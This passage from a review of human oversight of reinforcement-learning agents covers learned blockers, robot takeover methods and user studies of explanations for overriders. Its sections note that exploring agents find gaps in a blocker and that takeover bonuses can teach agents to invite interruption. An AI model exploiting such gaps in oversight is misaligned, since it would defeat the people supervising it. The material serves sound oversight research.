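The first blocker kept deaths low for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. In the videos, the researchers saw the agent run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looks different from the others in the game, and the blocker apparently didn't recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker. Average deaths fell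 from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

The repair took only twenty minutes, but somebody had to notice the problem first. The researchers had tested the blocker on frames held back from the same early play, and 16 million frames later the agent goes to places that early play never reached. Bad luck was only part of the reason for the gaps, because an agent that explores at random and keeps whatever scores well is, in effect, searching for the blocker's mistakes. A person's ordinary labelling errors can therefore become exploits long after the person has stopped labelling.

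### Why the blocker has to stay on

To test whether the blocker could be switched off once an agent had learned to avoid disasters, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalties but were never blocked. These agents learned to avoid most disasters, but their disaster rate levelled off above zero. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a whole game, so causing a disaster could never benefit the agent. Even the blocked agent still attempted a disaster about once in every hundred games after it had mastered Pong.

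The explanation is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network keeps everything it has learned in the same parameters, and each round of training adjusts them to fit recent experience. Once the agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its recent experience no longer contains the penalty. Updates that improve its play elsewhere slowly change what it would do near the bottom, until it tries the forbidden move and has to learn again to avoid it.

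There was a simpler possibility. The agent chose its actions partly at random, so it might just have been drawing an unlikely move now and then. The researchers separated the two explanations by turning off the learning, the randomness, or both, and counting attempted disasters per game:

| | Chooses partly at random | Always takes its most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 | 0.079 |
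| Learning turned off | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing only the randomness made the results worse, while stopping the learning improved them in both columns. The probability that the still-learning agent would take a disastrous action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the agent had become good at the game.

A clean record gives an overseer some evidence about an agent whose parameters no longer change, but much weaker evidence about one that is still learning. Further training may have undone an earlier correction, and nothing in the agent's ordinary play would reveal it.

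### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time a blocker needs:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each one that shows an attempted disaster, and *N* is the number of disasters the blocker needs in its training data. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

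$$0.8\times166\times120\approx15{,}900\text{ seconds}\approx4.4\text{ hours}$$

ρ was small at first only because the untrained agent kept moving towards the bottom of the screen. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved that well, collecting the same 120 examples to train the network would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous work or roughly 330 eight-hour days.

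Training a blocker takes more human time when the agent is better. Some disasters are also hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

The researchers suggest several solutions. An agent could seek out disasters early, perhaps in simulation, which lowers ρ. The person could explain why an action is bad, so that the blocker needs fewer examples. Or the person could rest while the agent is in familiar situations and return when it leaves them, but whatever calls the person back must never miss a new danger, which is close to the original problem.

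The formula also assumes that people stay equally good at oversight as disasters become rarer. At 166 observations per disaster, the Pong overseer saw an attempt about every two minutes. At 100,000, they would see one every 22 hours of watching. Two researchers who had designed the test and knew what to look for managed the easy version for an afternoon, but this isn't evidence that anyone could manage when attempts are 22 hours apart.

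### From blocking to taking over

Blocking an agent's actions suits a game with only a few buttons, but it can't free a robot arm that has jammed a plug against the edge of a socket. Robot researchers therefore moved towards takeovers, in which a person controls the robot and corrects its mistake.

Much of this work began in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy a person's actions. An early method, DAgger, let the learner act and asked an expert to name the right action in the situations it reached, without giving the expert full control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that this is less safe, and that people give worse answers because the controls seem to lag. They let the person decide when to take over and when to hand back, and tested the method on simulated and real driving. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) lets the machine decide when to call the person,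 which it does when a situation is new or risky, within a limit on human help. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) return that decision to the person but use interventions as the reward signal. The agent learns to avoid whatever led to a takeover, so it can improve even if the person's own actions are mediocre. The person also decides when to intervene in HIL-SERL, the system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It stores the person's actions together with the agent's and trains on both, with a reward for completing the task. Most of the robot studies below either build on HIL-SERL or compare themselves with it.

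### When people actually step in

Sessions with real people are slow, so developers often test such methods on simulated overseers. They commonly assume that a person compares the robot's current action with the best one available and steps in if it is much worse. In November 2026, *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues) checked this assumption against people's real behaviour.

Eight people familiar with remote control of robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs totaled about 200,000 steps, and the people controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of them. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a hand controller. The researchers scored the runs using the value function of a reference policy, which they trained separately for each task.

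By that measure, the robot's individual actions just before a takeover hardly differed from its actions at other times. But for every participant and every task, people took over after a stretch in which the value had stopped rising or had begun to fall. This fits the assumption by Zhu and colleagues that an overseer waits until errors have accumulated over a recent window. However, the paper describes participants as stepping in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress. If the experimenters also instructed them in those words, the instructions would partly explain the finding.

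Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the pattern into a model of the overseer. It starts from the progress that the robot has made over the last *k* steps:

$$\text{progress}=V^{*}(s_t)-V^{*}(s_{t-k})$$

Here *V*\* is the reference value function. If progress falls below a threshold δ, the simulated person intervenes with probability α. Otherwise they intervene with probability β, which allows for interventions the model doesn't account for. The researchers chose *k* and δ to match the human data, using the same values for all people and tasks.

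On human data not used to fit it, the model predicted 61% of the interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of single actions. It was still poor at predicting what one person would do at one moment. Only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, compared with 11% for the other model and 8% for random guessing at the true intervention rate.

The researchers also tested whether the progress model could replace people in an experiment. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. When the progress model supervised instead, the ranking was the same. A random order of six methods would match once in 720 tries on average, so the match is unlikely to be luck, although the human ranking may be unreliable with only four people and two tasks. The rival simulated overseers produced different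 rankings. For example, HG-DAgger looked better than it should when the simulated person reacted to single bad actions.

The progress model leaves out what the overseer expects the robot to do next. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, put that at the centre. Their example is a robot arm moving fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. A person grabs the controls because they predict a collision, before seeing it, and would be less bothered if the jar were plastic. In their model the probability of stepping in is

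$$\Phi\left(Q(s,a_{\text{person}})-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat{\pi}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-c\right)$$

where *Q* is the value of an action, *c* is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns a score of zero into 50%. The important symbol is π̂, the person's mental model of the robot's policy. The robot's real policy doesn't appear at all.

When a policy is opaque, two passengers with the same skill and the same view of the road can differ in how often they intervene, because they expect the car to do different things. Suppose, for illustration, that braking is worth 8 to the passenger behind the van, driving on is worth 2, and *c* is 1. A passenger who knows that the car will drive on has a score of 5 and almost certainly intervenes. One who believes that it will brake, as it always has, has a score of −1 and intervenes about 16% of the time.

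In a study with ten people and a real robot arm, the MILE model predicted interventions better than a plain neural network did, and better than always guessing "no intervention". Each participant had first watched the robot attempt the block-fitting task three times, which makes a mediocre policy's behavior fairly easy to predict. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate mental model of the robot, and that MILE ignores people who wait to see whether the robot recovers. The two accounts probably describe different cases, since someone who knows how the robot behaves can act on a prediction, while someone who doesn't has to wait for progress to stall.

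### What people do with the controls

The *Q-OIL* data also show that after people took over, their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. On average, an action during a takeover left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from its goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times when people demonstrated a task from the start. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it began.

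One reason is that people were often solving the task in a different way from the agent. A gripper can approach an object from the left or the right, and a reward for success alone doesn't favour either. The person couldn't see which approach the agent was settling on, so they might pull it towards the other. The timing condition doesn't capture this effect of opacity, since a timely and competent override can still undo what the agent has learned. The figures above also somewhat understate how good the interventions were, because the measure came from a policy with its own preferred solution and may undervalue a good move towards a different one.

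Taking over is harder still when the robot is humanoid. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers at the robot maker XPENG and three universities trained a humanoid to erase a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. A supervisor paused the robot when failure looked likely. An operator in a virtual-reality headset then tried to match the robot's posture before taking control. Even skilled operators began with what the paper calls an adaptation stage, in which they hesitated, drew back a hand, or needed time to get used to the robot's position.

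A robot that copies everything the person does will also copy the adaptation stage. When the humanoid was trained on the corrections with a method like HG-DAgger, it did worse on both tasks than the policy it had started from, and it often moved hesitantly. *ROVE* instead estimates the value of each stretch of behaviour, gives more weight to recoveries that went well, and treats the adaptation stage as part of the failure. Over three rounds of corrections, success rose from 45% to 80% at the whiteboard (from 9 to 16 of 20 trials) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at the toaster (from 17 to 26 of 30). The researchers removed the pause before each takeover from the data, which makes sense for training. A humanoid at a whiteboard can stand still while its operator gets ready, but in a moving car that pause would use up some of the time available to intervene.

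Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use imperfect corrections more selectively. People may correct a movement consistently in one direction and erratically in another. Someone plugging in a charger might always fix its height but vary how they approach the socket. *BEE* learns how much the corrections vary along each dimension of the movement, keeps the policy close to them along the consistent dimensions, and leaves the others to RL. In a task of hanging up a bag of snacks, it had a success rate of 85% and a human intervention rate of 17%, compared with 21.7% and 62% for a method without this distinction.

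Teegavarapu and colleagues took a third approach and treated a takeover as a hint about where to explore. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for every step that the person controls. Because RL passes value backwards, a bonus of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 adds 0.45 to the value of the state just before the takeover, where the robot was in trouble. The agent would therefore learn to invite interruption, the opposite of the avoidance that worried Orseau and Armstrong. In a small grid test, an agent trained this way got stuck and never reached its goal. The remedy is to keep two value estimates and leave the bonus out of the one used to value future states. With that change, the method reached success rates 10 to 50% higher than its competitors' on a real arm, with almost 30% less human effort, although a single person supervised those runs.

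### Handing the timing to a learned module

If people mostly step in when progress stalls, a machine could watch for the same sign. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, had built such a system in June, some months before the *Q-OIL* study appeared. One network estimates how far the task has come, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second computes a risk score from the recent trend:

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\left[\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}\right]$$

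ε is the progress expected at each step and Δ*V* is the progress actually made, so the sum grows when the robot falls behind for several steps in a row. The factor γ<sub>r</sub> makes older steps count for less. The term in front reduces the score near the end of the task: after the same stall, a robot 30% of the way through scores seven times as high as one at 90%.

When the score passes a threshold, the module takes over. It searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation, looks up a good state that the robot reached later in that episode, and steers towards it. Saunders's blocker could replace an action but had no procedure for getting the agent out of trouble. In tests on two tasks, removing the memory lowered success from 95% to 85%, even though the module still detected trouble as accurately as before.

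Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. It learns during training which of three controllers should act: the agent's own policy, a controller that steers back to the path of a successful demonstration, or a scripted one that plans movements from the positions of the objects. Each use of the last two carries a small penalty. The system also has to learn when to hand back control. Reliable help makes this harder, because the policy's improvement can't be measured if it never acts alone. The system therefore regularly makes the policy work without help for limited periods. It lengthens these periods after the policy repeatedly passes them and shortens them after the policy acts unsafely or goes badly off course. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate went from zero to 88%.

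Both groups used five real tasks and one robot arm, and compared their systems with HIL-SERL, where the person does all the intervening:

| Study | System | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, June 2026 | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, October 2026 | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
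| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The June study tested each system in 100 trials, so the seven extra successes could well be due to chance. The reduction in human control is much too large for that. But under UniIntervene++, a person or an automatic system still took over from the learned policy for 56% of training steps, and nearly all of that control was automatic. The robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks where the researchers tried going without the scripted controller. Preparing such a controller presumably also takes human work, which a count of steps leaves out.

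These modules detect when a robot has stopped making progress. Deng and colleagues say that stalled progress, not catastrophic failure, is the main burden in training real robots, so the choice is sensible. But a car in its bad lane keeps making progress until it hits the van, so these modules would miss the problem. Deng and colleagues also point out that recovery can start too early or too late if the progress estimate is wrong. Both systems therefore keep a person ready to step in for rare and unsafe failures, and that person now handles the hardest cases with less practice than before.

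### One operator's habits

In the table, HIL-SERL needed a person for 34% of steps in June and 54% in October. The sets of tasks differ, but the gap remains on tasks that appear in both. The figure rose from 30.5% to 63.1% for wiping a whiteboard and from 49.8% to 76.6% for folding a towel, with the same type of arm and overlapping teams. Other changes in the set-ups may have mattered. Still, when a person decides when to intervene, the amount of intervention depends partly on that person, so any reported reduction depends on how readily the operator intervened in the comparison run.

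A system that learns from takeovers also learns the operator's habits. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with 16 joints while an operator could take over by pressing a pedal. Their model learns to predict whether the operator will be in control at the next step, and the policy is penalized for heading towards states where a takeover is predicted. The predictor resembles a learned blocker, but it discourages actions instead of vetoing them. On a drawer-pulling task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. With the pedal disabled, the hand opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 without the predictor.

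One operator made all the interventions and knew which method was running. Each method had only one training run per task. The operator followed a fixed rule of taking over only if the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object. Yin and colleagues warn that the system might need to be recalibrated for an operator who is more cautious or less cautious. They also kept the prediction out of the agent's value estimates so that one person's caution wouldn't affect them. An operator who always steps in late would still teach the policy that only the last moment is dangerous.

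The overseers in these experiments were the researchers themselves, trained operators, or volunteers who already knew how to steer a robot. They had chosen to spend the session watching it, so few of them resembled a passenger. Their agents failed often, which kept them busy, but overseers will have less to do as the modules improve. Someone who controls only 0.8% of the steps still has to watch the rest to know when to step in. The published savings count the time people spend at the controls but not the time they spend watching.

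## User studies of whether explanations help people predict and stop an agent

In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, whether a person takes over depends on what they expect the robot to do, which may differ from its real policy. Explanations are meant to bring that expectation closer to the policy.

Researchers have invented many ways to explain RL agents but have tested few of them on people. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable RL (XRL) included a user study.

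### Five kinds of explanation

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most influenced the agent's output. If the agent is driving a car behind a van, the map might show the van in bright red and the empty right lane in grey. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, made such maps for a simple war game. They altered the objects in a scene, for example by removing a tank or changing its health by 30%, and made each object brighter the more its alteration changed the network's output. A saliency map doesn't show what the agent will do about the van, and could look the same whether the car is about to brake or accelerate.

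A reward breakdown splits the value of each action into the types of reward that contribute to it:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *c* ranges over the types of reward. Suppose the car's estimated value is 5 for moving left (6 for speed and −1 for crash risk) and 3.5 for staying in its lane (4 for speed and −0.5 for crash risk). The passenger can see that the car is moving left for the speed and that it estimates a low crash risk there. If the left lane is in fact dangerous, the −1 is a warning sign that the estimate is too low.

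A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "had the car braked one second earlier, it would have missed the van". In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) generate counterfactuals for crashes by searching for alternatives to the car's last five actions and replaying them in a simulator. They discard any sequence that still ends in a crash. Among the rest, they prefer those that change few actions, change them as late as possible, and would probably still work if the other cars behaved differently. They use actions rather than positions because knowing that the car would have been safe in the next lane doesn't help if another vehicle was blocking the way there.

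An explanation can also be a sentence in plain language, such as "the car is moving left because the van ahead is slow and the left lane is empty". Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, produce such sentences by training a decision tree to imitate the agent, listing the rules that the tree applies in the current situation, and having a language model turn the list into prose. The method needs only recordings of the agent's behaviour, not access to its network. But the reasons come from the tree, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons may not match how the agent decides.

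A policy summary is a selection of recorded clips that shows how the agent behaves in general. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one way to choose them, which is to pick the states that matter most according to the agent's own value estimates. A method called HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

On an empty road, every action might be worth about 8, so the difference is close to zero. Just behind a van, braking might be worth 7 and accelerating −3, so the difference is 10 and the summary includes that moment. This method relies on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong. If the agent wrongly values all actions in the left lane about equally, that lane gets a low score, and the summary may leave out what the passenger needs to see.

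### Why the timing of an explanation matters

Researchers call the first four kinds local because they usually explain a single action. A policy summary is global because it covers the whole policy. Menkes and colleagues chose a global explanation for their takeover study because they doubted that people could take in an explanation of every state as it occurred and decide immediately.

Anderson and colleagues gave people up to eight minutes for most of the decisions in their game, while the passenger behind the van had seven seconds in total. The passenger needs a couple of seconds to read even a short sentence and more time to judge whether the stated reason is good, and by then the car has made several more decisions.

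With a global explanation, the person does this work before the drive. The informed overseer in the earlier timeline, who treated the lane change itself as a warning, could have learned to do so from a few clips. But the person then has to remember the clips and recognise a similar situation during the drive. Local explanations may still teach people something general if they study many in advance, which is roughly what Anderson and colleagues tested.

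### Predicting the next move

The 124 participants at Oregon State University had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a game in which it attacked one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. Each time, participants predicted the attack before seeing what the agent did. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

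Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation, reward bars and maps, described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The reward bars seem to have contributed more than the maps. Participants who saw the bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

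The reward bars also showed a flaw that was not apparent from the agent's behaviour. The agent had learned with Sarsa, whose value estimates reflect the effects of the random moves an agent makes while it explores. Some of those moves had hit its own side, so its estimates still included penalties for friendly damage, even for attacks on enemies. In play, it attacked its own side only when it had no alternative. Eight of the roughly sixty participants who saw the reward bars noticed the error, and none of the other participants did.

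The explanations didn't reliably help people predict the agent's next move, which matters more to an overseer than describing the agent well afterwards and is evidently a different skill. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At four decision points, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly. At the least intuitive ones, every group did worse than guessing. At three others, the people who saw both maps and bars did worst and the people who saw neither did best. Some people in the group with both tried to take everything into account, and that group ran out of time 17 times, against 10 times for the other three groups combined. No group improved over the session.

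### Recognising what the agent is after

Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's overall goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it tried to die quickly. One hundred people recruited online saw moments from the game, each with an explanation of what an agent would do there, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

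| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two forward-looking explanations did best, although the reward forecast's score was high mainly because of one goal. People shown the forecast identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, and they could do so from the minus sign because no other agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals the average was about 30%. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the picture that matter to the network for a given goal differ from those people consider important, so a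 map can consistently mislead.

People were also reluctant to believe that an agent had a strange goal. When they saw only the agent's next action, they chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, though these were correct in only 200. Towers and colleagues think people may prefer to assume that an agent is playing sensibly. If so, overseers will be slow to recognise an agent that has learned to pursue a strange goal.

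Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With the sentence about the next action, people who were "very confident" were right 20.8% of the time, and those who were "unconfident" were right 28.6% of the time. Confident people were clearly more accurate only with the videos, where the figures were 60.3% and 31.2%. People did little better than chance with the sentence, yet they rated their understanding of it almost as highly as their understanding of the video. People may therefore feel as well informed by a useless explanation as by a good one.

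### Why plain language did better in another test

Zhang and colleagues got a much more favourable result with 29 participants, who watched part of a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation, and predicted again. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with the tree-based explanation as with none, which would raise someone's accuracy from 50% to 80%. These explanations worked about as well as ones written by a human expert, although a difference would be hard to detect with so few people.

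The gain can't come from the second attempt alone, because other explanations didn't produce it. When the language model was given a list of the agent's recent observations and actions, without the tree's rules, the odds of a correct prediction were about a fourteenth of those with the tree-based version. Together, the two ratios suggest that people predicted worse with these explanations than with none.

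Participants did not notice the difference in quality. They showed no significant preference when asked whether the tree-based explanation or the one written from recent actions helped more. In interviews, some said an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also marked statements they believed were false, but their marks were not significantly related to which statements were false.

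The results differ from those of the Pacman study partly because the tasks differ. People who are told that the engineer goes to unexplored rooms and ignores rubble can predict its next step almost directly. In Ms. Pacman, people had to infer a goal from a single move, and a step to the left is compatible with all four goals. The rescue agents also followed hand-written strategies, which are probably easier to summarize in a few rules than a policy learned by trial and error.

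Neither test quite matches what an overseer has to predict. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that next-action tests are easy to run but may have little practical value, since an agent can take thousands of actions to reach its goal. It would be more useful for a passenger to predict an intermediate aim, or sub-goal, such as whether the car is about to overtake. Experiments on sub-goals are harder to set up because there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, and therefore which answers are correct.

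### Finding the cause of a failure

Local explanations are more likely to help after a crash, when people have time to study them. Gajcin and Dusparic tested theirs on 60 people who were not experts in RL. Each participant studied ten crashes from a highway simulation. One group was given full counterfactuals, which showed both the action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other was told only which action to change. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to identify which action could have been changed to prevent each crash and what the car should have done instead.

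| | Full counterfactual | Faulty action only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected it | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The extra information in the full counterfactuals made no difference to how well participants did, but they rated the full counterfactuals as more useful and more detailed, and reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying because it could lead people to use a system they don't really understand. Every participant received some explanation, so it is unclear whether either version helped.

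*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of counterfactual, which worked well. The agents made coffee in a small simulated world, from recipes with unusual ingredients such as lava. The researchers trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object to cause the agent difficulty. Seventy people watched four such failures and tried to identify each change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess had a one in sixteen chance of being right.

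All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots. Next to each snapshot, 37 of them also saw a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to do the right thing. To generate these pictures, Singh and colleagues added a second model to an agent that already had a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They trained the second model on the same experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state.

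| What the researchers changed | With the pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object that the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object that it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object that it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object that it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The first row comes closest to the problem of an opaque policy. The missing object wasn't needed to make coffee, but the agent's behavior depended on it, perhaps because the agent had come to use it as a landmark. Almost no participants worked this out unaided, and most missed it even with the pictures.

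The task was easier than a real diagnosis because the agents were designed to be brittle, each failure had a single cause, and the researchers made sure that one of the four snapshots showed the moment when the agent went wrong. People with the pictures also reported more trust in the system, even though they had just watched it fail four times.

The two studies probably differ mainly in when people saw the explanation. In the coffee study, it concerned the failure they were investigating and stayed on the screen, so they could compare two pictures and find the difference. People in the highway study had to apply what they had learned from old crashes to new ones. An overseer has to do the same, because the crash they need to prevent hasn't happened yet. Speed also matters. People in the coffee study took about three and a half minutes per failure with or without the pictures, which is fine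 for an investigation but about thirty times as long as the passenger behind the van has.

### Letting people search for the fault

Someone who suspects a fault may want to see particular situations instead of a fixed set of clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a search tool for this and tests it on the car described earlier, whose planted fault appears in lane 2 above another car. The user uses menus to specify how a clip should begin and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. For example, the user might ask for clips that begin in lane 1 and end in lane 4, with the car behind another vehicle throughout. The software translates the query into a logical formula and searches recorded driving for matches. The highway menus allow 30,000 different queries.

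Thirteen graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning tried to find the trigger. They saw two clips of the fault, made a guess, and then checked it. Eight used the search tool, and five watched clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected. The researchers scored answers from 0 for an unrelated guess to 3 for the exact trigger.

The average score with the search tool rose from 1.0 for the first guess to 1.88 for the final answer, and four of the eight people who used it found the exact trigger. Among the five who saw the fixed clips, the average fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and only one ended with the right answer. Three of them had the right idea but gave it up for one that was too general. They couldn't ask, for instance, for a clip of the car above another vehicle in lane 3, which would have shown whether the lane mattered.

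With so few people, the difference in final scores could easily be due to chance. How they worked is more convincing, since six of the eight people with the tool revised their first guess after seeing their query results, compared with one of the five without it. The tool can find only what is in its library, and the user has to think of the right query. The students knew that a trigger existed and had about 45 minutes with a researcher beside them. These conditions suit a tester looking for bad lanes before a car goes on the road, who can then warn its passengers.

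### Deciding when to take over

Menkes and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to override. Their policy summaries are sets of clips meant for someone who may have to take over. They first had to decide how to pick the clips. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five from 1,000 recorded drives, so they wanted a score for how good a set is and a way to search for sets with good scores.

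They proposed three scores. Two of them rely on a group of networks that estimate the value of the agent's actions, trained once on all the recordings and once on the candidate summary alone. The first score compares how much the networks disagree with one another in the two cases, on the theory that a good summary settles the situations that are hard to judge. The second measures how far the average estimate from the summary is from the average estimate from all the recordings. The third takes a more direct approach. It trains a simple model to imitate the agent using only the clips in the summary *S*, and then checks how well the model predicts the agent's actions in recordings outside the summary:

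$$\text{Score}(S)=\frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tilde{D}}\log P_{S}(a\mid s)$$

Here *D̃* is the set of held-out recordings and *P<sub>S</sub>* is the probability that the imitating model gives to the agent's real action. An action the model gave a 90% chance adds −0.11 to the sum, and one it gave a 10% chance adds −2.3. If the summary shows no driving in the left lane, the model will predict badly there and the score will drop. Summaries that include the bad lane therefore score higher, without anyone having to know that the lane is bad.

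A genetic algorithm searched for a summary with a high score. It started with random sets of clips, then repeatedly kept some of the best sets, mixed clips from pairs of good sets, and added new random sets.

In a pilot study, people saw a summary of one agent and had to pick that agent out from among others. If the summary contained a crash, they tended to choose an agent that crashed, regardless of its speed or lane changes. They also found seven clips too many, so the main study used five.

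The main study had 160 participants and used only the third score. Each person watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary of the car with one bad lane, then answered ten questions. Each question showed two driving scenes that stopped after a while, and the person chose the one in which they would take over. In five questions, one scene stopped just as the agent was about to drive badly. The other five had no clear answer and were excluded from the analysis.

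People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognize that driving in the left lane required a takeover. This is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn from a few clips where to override an agent and apply this to new scenes.

The experiment covers only part of the overseer's job. Because the scenes were paused, it didn't test how fast people could judge them, and the pause showed participants which moment to judge. Participants also saw the scenes in pairs and had to take over in exactly one of the two. They therefore never had to decide whether to intervene at all, and the results can't show how often they would interrupt a car that was driving well. Such false alarms made up about half of the loss due to opacity in the invented example earlier.

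Another weakness is that everyone saw a summary. A high-scoring summary may have helped people, or a low-scoring one may have misled them into thinking that the left lane was fine. A third group with no summary would have settled this. The fault was also easy to learn, since a passenger can remember "watch the left lane" much more easily than a rule that combines speed, distance and traffic.

### Judging whether a correction worked

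An overseer who corrects an agent also has to decide whether the retrained version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people and an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, people watched the agent, marked the moves they disagreed with, and gave the moves they preferred. The software then offered the new policy that agreed with the most corrections so far, from a set trained in advance.

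An agent that follows a person's corrections isn't necessarily a better agent. It may make all the preferred moves on the board where the person gave feedback but walk into lava on another. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board, but only 65% improved its average performance across 18 different boards.

The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group watched them on the feedback board, one on a random board, and one on a board chosen because the two policies' scores differed most there. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that updates could make the agent worse. Even so, when an update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched the feedback board rejected it only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched the board where the scores differed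 most.

Their mistake is understandable, because they had asked for a change and saw the agent make it where they had asked for it. A replay of the same situation shows whether the agent followed the correction, but people also take it as evidence of whether the agent improved. Replays did help people judge an update's effect on the replayed board. When an update had helped, people who saw the feedback board were right about its effect there 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the contrasting board.

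The two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations overall, rating the replay 4.98 and the contrasting board 4.90. People rated the replay higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A designer who relied on these ratings might well choose the replay, and users would then accept more of the harmful updates.

However, the researchers found the contrasting board by scoring both policies with the true reward. An engineer who has that reward can compare the policies' average scores and doesn't need to ask a person. The method would be more useful if it chose boards on which the policies behave most differently, whatever the score, but the experiment didn't test that version.

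### Whether the tests measured the right thing

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by what people can do with it, which they call actionability. Ratings of satisfaction or trust can show what people like, but they aren't enough to show that an explanation works. The studies above support this. Overestimating how well one understands an agent is a safety problem for an overseer, because someone who wrongly feels sure that the car will brake has no reason to reach for the pedal. Gyevnar and Towers warn that people with strong but mistaken beliefs may be worse off than people who got no explanation.

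They also recommend that every study include a group without explanations, but fewer than half of these studies did. The table also shows whether people could see or consult the explanation while they answered.

| Study | Main comparison | Explanation available during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | No explanation | No, for predictions |
| Towers and colleagues | Random guessing | Yes |
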